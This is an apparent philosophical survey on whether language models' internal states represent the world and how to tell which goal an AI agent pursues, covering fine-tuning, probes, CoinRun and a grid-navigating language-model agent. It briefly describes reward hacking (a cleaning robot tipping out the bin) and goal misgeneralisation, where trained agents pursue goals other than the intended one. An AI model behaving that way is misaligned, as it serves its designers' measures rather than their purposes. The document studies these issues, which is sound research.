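Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one castaway. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and it seems to mean nothing by the signal for "coconut".

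Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with two conditions from function-based theories. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who have dealt with the world wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium either, yet we can think about it because of what others have told us. Williams is more cautious, because people often write about coconuts when none are around, and about things that are past, fictional or false.

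The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main proposal is that fine-tuning meets it. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with fewer falsehoods. The inner states that survive fine-tuning do so because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. These states then have a function that concerns the world, and the model can give a false answer because one of them fails to perform that function.

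In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, since base models are already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate matters, and that simple animals can have states with content. This answers the objection as stated, but their view has a strange consequence. If pre-training alone produced exactly the weights that another model reached after fine-tuning, the two models would give the same answers, yet some states would have content only in the fine-tuned model.

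Their second proposal is that pre-training is sometimes enough. A situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the activations so that one player's piece counted as the other's, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

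Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this proposal to domains like games, which have fixed pieces and strict rules. Even there, a critic could say that the list of moves determines the position on the board, so a state that tracks the position still tracks a fact about the text. Millière and Buckner add that later studies found local and sometimes conflicting rules inside Othello-GPT rather than one consistent model of the board.

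### Word statistics, human beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the function-based approach but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of answers.

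An example from Williams shows why the choice matters. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and nobody has retrained the model. Suppose also that in the training text, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Sydney" more often than by "Canberra", although the people who judge answers know that Canberra is correct.

| The model's answer | Judged by word statistics | Judged by raters' beliefs | Judged by the facts |
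|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney", for Australia | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| "Warsaw", after the move | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| "Kraków", after the move | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

Williams agrees that the first standard is the right one for a base model's answers. Pre-training does nothing to discourage a false sentence if it is the most likely continuation. He thinks fine-tuning changes the standard to something like truth, because people reject answers for being bad.

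But a rater can reward only the answers she believes are correct. If she thinks that Warsaw is still the capital, she will reward "Warsaw" and not "Kraków". This is the distality problem again, with the rater's belief in place of the pattern on the frog's retina. The difference is that a retinal pattern alone never fed the frog, whereas in fine-tuning an answer that matches the rater's belief is rewarded even if the belief is false.

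A defender could answer that the facts explain why most raters believe what they do, so tracking the facts may be the easiest way to predict many raters' judgements. That is plausible for capitals, but where raters share a mistake, a model that tracks their beliefs will get more reward than one that tracks the truth. The case that the states represent human beliefs is therefore stronger there.

The argument also depends on people giving the rewards. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from a combination of images, language and records of movement. They argue that some states in these systems persist because they help the system choose successful actions. Whether a gripper has picked up a cup doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the cup. But a camera or a robotic body isn't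 enough to make a system's states about the world. A model trained only to match pictures with captions may have states that are only about pictures and captions.

Conceptual role could also explain what a network's states represent, without appeal to links between those states and the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes this approach and treats truth and reference as parts of the practice of using language. Millière and Buckner doubt that correlations between words amount to the inferential roles the theory needs. They also point out that the conceptual roles in Block's theory extend from the senses to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward way.

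### A link borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the comparison between the model and the frog. Selection favoured frogs whose cells helped them catch their own food. Fine-tuning changes the model's states, but only the raters have dealt with the world, and they pass on only a score for a piece of text. The model's link to the world therefore derives from theirs. He adds that the frog's cell stops firing when the fly goes away, whereas real fires are only remote causes of a model's states about fire.

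He imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon associate "outside" with a deadly vacuum, but the model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

The example shows how completely such a model depends on text, but it does not show that the model's states lack content. A person who had only read about Earth might give the same advice, and we would say that she was wrong about Mars. Thinking about something also cannot always require a current connection to it, because Scott can think about his childhood cat when no cat is there. Cojocariu can reply that Scott once met the cat, and that even our thoughts about uranium build on things we have touched and seen, whereas a text-only model has no such encounters to build on.

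Coelho Mollo and Millière answer this kind of worry by separating how a state got its content from whether it has any. A state could get its content from human raters and still keep it when nobody is reading the output, in which case the content doesn't depend on an interpreter. But this explanation starts with raters who already have beliefs, like the teacher who corrects a child's use of "bird". Fine-tuning may therefore explain how a model comes to represent Warsaw, but not how representation first arose in a world without any.

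### Functions from present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes to explain what a network's states represent by what people use the system for, not by its training history. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part of the system has the deployment function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's job, even if nobody knows the part exists.

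The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that lasted, so forming the plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, a state in a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about capital cities if it helps the chatbot answer factual questions by carrying that information.

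Unlike Cummins's causal-role functions, deployment functions allow for malfunction, because people's purposes determine what the system is supposed to do. They also give a reason to treat the facts, rather than raters' beliefs, as the content of the network's states, since someone who asks for Poland's capital usually wants to know what it is. The paper argues that deployment functions also suit researchers, who want to explain how a model succeeds or fails at its present job.

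The drawback is that content then depends on users' minds. If one company used a network to answer questions and another used the same network to imitate popular misconceptions, the same state could be correct in the first use and incorrect in the second. That may be acceptable for an artefact, but it would not help explain what brain states represent, because brains have no users.

### Colours, cities and capitals

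Researchers can measure structural correspondence directly, so it might seem to avoid these disputes. Williams surveys the evidence for it. In a 2021 study, words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the pattern of similarities modestly matched a standard map of perceived colour. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in models' activations along which places and events lined up in roughly their real order.

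Williams warns that the training text might explain these matches. "Turquoise" and "navy" occur in similar sentences, so a model that captured only the statistics of colour words would also end up with something like a map of colour. The question is therefore whether the model exploits the map's correspondence to colours or to word statistics.

An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues gives some evidence that models use relations between their states. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a vector to the activations, and without this step the model would have said "Poland". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. The model answered "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. In many cases the right city only moved up the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases the vector had no effect.

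In 2023 Chen and colleagues found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true position, the models became much worse at completing sentences about which country the city was in. Pushing the activations towards the true position helped only slightly.

Williams sees two gaps in this result. The models had only pre-training, so by his standard the researchers should have checked whether the answers became less probable, not whether they became less true. They also didn't compare the actual pairs of countries and capitals with the main alternative, the pairs that occur together most often, such as Australia and Sydney. He proposes strengthening or weakening a model's match with each set of pairs separately. The change that affected the model's success more would show which correspondence the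 model exploits.

### Decoding a state, altering it and finding it in error

The different kinds of evidence are easier to distinguish in a small network. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues trained a network to find the values of variables in symbolic programs. For example, if the first line of a program sets a to 7, the second sets b to a, and the third sets c to b, the network can follow the chain to find that c is 7.

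Wu and colleagues altered the network's inner states and measured how its answers changed. They found that parts of the network passed information from one position in the program to another. The route depended on how the lines were connected, regardless of which letters and numbers they contained. The network relied on shortcuts early in training and developed this general method later.

A researcher can try to decode the value of c from the network's activations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the activations carry information about the value, but this supports only the claim that the two covary. A probe may also have detected something other than what the researcher was looking for. In a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann, probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true did worse than chance on the negations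 of the same statements.

Large models make such accidents more likely. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the argument that, because different models' activations increasingly resemble one another, the models are converging on the structure of reality. They reply that similarity between models can't solve the disjunction problem, since two models might both respond to dogs and to horses in poor light. They also report a mathematical result that the number of chance correlations grows with the size of the models. Correcting for this made many of the resemblances disappear.

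Information can be present in a state without affecting the output, so to test whether the network uses it, the researcher has to change the state. One method, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, replaces the state's value with the one it would have had on a different input. Suppose the network is running the program above, and the researcher inserts the state from a run in which a was 3. If the answer changes from 7 to 3, the network was using that state. This supports accounts based on causal role, and exploitation and Millikan's consumers both require it. It isn't enough for content, because a part can affect the output without representing anything.

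**Error.** Millière and Buckner describe a further test, using a model that wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. To apply it to the program, a researcher would take a case in which the network answers 3 when the value is 7 and check whether the probe reads the state as 3. The researcher would then change the state to 7 and nothing else. If the answer becomes 7, there is some evidence that the network went wrong because it misrepresented the value, not because a later step failed.

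Only this test concerns misrepresentation, and it needs a standard of correctness that no probe can supply. The standard is easy to find here because the program determines the value and training rewarded the network for giving it. A selected-effects theorist can appeal to that history, and a defender of deployment functions can appeal to the job people use the network for. But suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and a probe then found "Warsaw" in a chatbot's activations. Before correcting the state to "Kraków", the researcher would have to decide whether it was about the capital, about what people believe or about which word usually comes next.

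## Judging whether an artificial agent has a goal, and which

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers have trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. A trained network repeatedly reaches the coin, which suggests that the coin is its goal. Showing this would take more than finding a state inside the network that represents the coin, because that state could work like a belief about where the coin is rather than a desire to reach it.

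### Training objectives, instructions and learned goals

People use "goal" for several things. A training objective is whatever the reward or loss measures. CoinRun gives 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, so its training objective is to get the coin. An instructed goal is one that someone states in a request, such as reaching a certain square on a map. The CoinRun network gets no instructions, but language models that act as agents usually do. A learned goal is the outcome, if there is one, that the trained system is aimed at.

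The goal an agent learns may not match its training objective. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare the suggestion that a language model's goal is to reduce its training loss to the claim that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Animals look for food and mates, and we don't expect them to think about fitness.

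Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue something other than what training rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The system gets a low score because it has learned the wrong goal, even though the reward is correct. When the reward itself is wrong, a system can get a high score by doing something nobody wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up might tip out the bin and start again.

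### Modelling a system as an agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting a system's actions. A device follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | path) = G / (G + D),

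where G is the average probability of the observed path over all the goals under consideration, and D is its average probability over all the devices. To work out G, they assume that an agent usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but sometimes takes another.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was in the square ahead. The scores below are −ln of the path's probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

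| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The scores in the first row differ by 6.85, so the agent description is about 940 times as probable as the device description. The second row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient.

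These results depend on which goals and devices the observer includes. We might say that the triangle in the fourth row wants to avoid walls, but the observer could not infer that goal because the list contained only balloons. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards others. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description scored 30.3, much better than the device description.

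A system can count as an agent without planning. One example is a network that was part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, which is far longer than "it wants to win". This is a reason to use the goal description, but it doesn't establish that anything in the network represents winning.

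### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares the predictions of a goal with random guessing. For a single decision,

MEG = the highest average value, over all models m, of ln m(a | s) − ln(1/n),

where a is the action that the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. There is one model for each level of success the system could have in reaching the goal. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving that level, so it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and how well the system pursues it.

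In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor can see whether cheese is to its left or right. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. The best model also gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese.
2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

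A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how much the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, not whether it seeks or avoids it.

Researchers can also use the measure to find the goal that best fits an agent's behavior, which may not be the goal its designers rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any square in a goal region. As they made the region larger, the agent's score for the rewarded goal fell because more ways of behaving would succeed, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better.

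They warn that the result depends heavily on which variables we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score if its goal can be to perform exactly those actions. Measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. If we leave out the variable the system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

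### Two goals that predict the same path

Suppose a robot moves around a grid with two rows and six columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, and a coin is in the bottom right corner. At each step, it makes the best move for its goal with probability 0.9 and each of the other three moves with probability about 0.033. We watch it make five moves to the right and reach the coin.

One observer thinks the robot is after the coin, and another thinks it is after the corner. On either view, moving right was always the best move, so the path had a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A robot that moved at random would have taken this path about once in a thousand tries. The path is good evidence against random movement, but it doesn't show which of the two goals the robot had.

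Watching the robot do this again wouldn't help either. By Bayes' rule, after n identical runs,

odds of coin to corner = starting odds × (0.59 / 0.59)ⁿ = starting odds.

While the coin is in the corner, the best moves from every square are the same whether the robot's goal is to reach the coin or to reach the corner, so even its mistakes can't show which goal it has. An observer can break the tie by preferring the simpler goal, but the choice then rests on that preference rather than on the data.

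Changing the grid can distinguish between hypotheses that previously fit equally well. The table gives the probability of each observation under four hypotheses. One is that the robot has no goal and just selects a move to the right nine times out of ten.

| Hypothesis | Coin in the corner; robot makes five moves right | Coin just above the start; first move is right | Coin in the corner, wall straight ahead; next move is up |
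|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the coin | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Aims at the corner | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tries to go right | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Moves at random | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the robot moves right when the coin is just above it, that one move favours the corner over the coin as its goal by 27 to 1. But the move doesn't count against the hypothesis that the robot has no goal. To rule that out, we have to put a wall in the way and see whether the robot goes round it.

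A different experiment might be needed to tell whether the goal is the corner or, say, the square farthest from the start. Some pairs of goals can't be told apart at all. A robot that values the coin at 10 and everything else at 0 behaves just like one that values it at 20 and everything else at 0. This pair may not be a problem, since both robots are after the coin. The harder cases are goals that lead to different behavior only in situations nobody has tried.

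Training an agent has the same limitation as watching one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if the training situations don't distinguish the rewarded goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained networks on many CoinRun levels, but always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The networks still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

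To test whether the wall was the network's goal, researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the network reached the wall, it continued through it. This suggests that the network was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

The network also estimated how much reward was still to come, and the training algorithm used this estimate to improve the network's choice of actions. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not there was a coin. In the levels with a permeable wall, it peaked just before the wall and fell as the character went through. The part that estimated reward therefore seemed to favour the wall, while the part that chose actions moved the character past it. Anyone who asks about "the network's goal" is assuming that both parts have the same goal.

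In a similar experiment, a network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the target was a colour or a shape.

Reaching the coin is weak evidence of wanting it. *CoinRun* (2023) took a network trained in the usual way and tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The network got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The network may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and so survived long enough to run into more coins.

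We also need to rule out that a network misses the coin because it can't cope with the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for several simple environments by scoring networks on the suspected goal, which had played no part in training. Networks that did badly on the rewarded goal did well on the suspected one, so they could still pursue a goal.

More varied training can change the learned goal. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made networks much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting network also found coins in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

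Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether behaviour in new situations follows any pattern. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

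They gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices with the formula

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should reach A first about 73% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they were never trained to compare.

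These preferences usually followed shape more than colour, unlike those of the network that chose the yellow gem. Agents also remained somewhat attracted to features of the first object after the second round of training. So we can't infer an agent's learned goal from its latest training objective alone. Brown and Young had some success predicting the preferences from the whole sequence of training. Still, an agent that was just drawn more strongly to crosses than to rings would also produce consistent scores, without representing an outcome it was trying to bring about.

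### Looking inside a language-model agent

An agent can have the right goal and still take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where things are. From its behaviour alone, we may not be able to tell whether it made such a mistake or has a different goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined behavioural tests with readings from inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and varied in how many walls they had, and the model could always see the whole grid.

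The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than favouring a particular direction, a conclusion we can't draw about the CoinRun network.

More strangely, the model sometimes picked up keys it did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

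Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the instructed goal explains most of what the model did, but the association also affected its behavior. The model may have had just a tendency to drift towards keys, rather than a second goal of collecting them.

The researchers trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe got about 70% of the squares right. It often marked several squares around the goal's true position as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares from that position, even on the largest grids. These readings gave a rough version of the model's own map, which might differ from the real grid.

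They then worked out the best moves on this map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the goal square but been wrong about where it was.

This is some evidence that the model acts on a mistaken map, but not decisive evidence. On any map, one or two of the four possible moves are often best, so some wrong moves would match the decoded map by chance. The single most likely map also predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grid did. Prediction improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several likely positions of the model and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as correct.

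Another probe was meant to decode the model's plan from its activations. Using activations recorded just after the model had reasoned about the problem, it predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. It was much less accurate on whole sequences, predicting five moves in a row at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

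Finally, they changed the activations to test whether this affected the model's behaviour. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. So although a probe can read the map from the activations, we don't know that the model uses it to make its choices.

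A map that marks the goal square is not in itself a desire to get there, because the instructions identify the goal square and a model that merely understood them would mark it too. To identify a desire, a researcher would have to find a state that sends the model to the marked square, then show that changing this state while leaving the map unchanged sends the model somewhere else.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

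Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score describes how well a system fits the model we use to study it, not a property the system has by itself.

Their main argument is that we can always describe a goal in more detail, and there seems to be no general way to say which details belong to the goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want this piece or any piece, might want to eat it now or keep it for later, or might only want to stop being hungry.

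They also doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goal. Two systems might pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow might still be looking for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, and did no better than chance.

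The experiment is weak evidence about agents because the small networks only sorted data points and did not act on anything. A different method might also have found what distinguished them. Arghal and colleagues, for example, read activations instead of weights and found information about the goal square.

The argument about cheese is stronger, but experiments can answer many of the questions it raises. We can replace one piece of cheese with another, or offer the mouse cheese that it can eat only tomorrow. Moving the coin in CoinRun settled a question of this kind. No experiment would reveal some of the finer details, but there may be no fact about those even for people. Smith and colleagues describe someone who says that he left his keycard at home. He may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

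Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley argue that explaining certain systems by beliefs and goals is the rational way to understand them. If they are right, a goal can depend on how an observer explains a system without being a matter of taste, because any reasonable observer would have to explain it that way. Their argument helps more in judging whether a system has a goal than in judging which goal it has. In the robot example, "coin" and "corner" were equally reasonable goals to attribute to the robot until someone moved the coin.

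Language models are harder to judge than mice. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually assume animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and so infer what they believe from what they do. But we know only what a language model does, so we are in the same position as the two interpreters of Ann at the drinks machine.

Some of the usual ways of finding out what someone believes or wants don't work well on language models. If we change the situation to see how a model reacts, we may change its beliefs, or it may respond to the new description by playing a role. We often judge people's sincerity by comparing what they say with what they do, but in a conversation, a language model only produces text. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write software or use tools may be easier to study, since their actions can contradict their statements.

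### What rival accounts imply about the CoinRun network

An interpretivist like Dennett will say that the network aims to reach the right-hand end of the level, or to get as far right as possible. On this view, the network had that aim even before anyone moved the coin, because it would have run past a coin placed elsewhere. Running past the coin is therefore not a failure to pursue its goal, though the people who trained it wanted it to get the coin. If a simple rule such as "go right and jump over things" predicted the network's behaviour equally well, the interpretivist would have no reason to mention a goal.

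Accounts based on selection start with what the network's behaviour did during training. Moving right earned a reward only because it led to the coin, so one can say that the network has the function of getting coins and fails when it runs past one. But training also favoured reaching the end of the level, since that was how the network got the coin. Neander's antelope raises the same problem. A theorist who picks the outcome the reward depended on will say the goal is the coin, just as Millikan's rule gives food as the content of the frog's state. One who picks the result the network can bring about by responding to what it detects will say the goal is the end of the level.

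If goals must come from a system's maintaining itself, the network has none of its own. It does nothing to keep itself going, and after training its weights stay the same whether it gets the coin or falls into lava. A defender of the habit-based account might point out that training did strengthen successful ways of acting, but it did so by a standard the programmers chose, much as a householder chooses a thermostat's setting.
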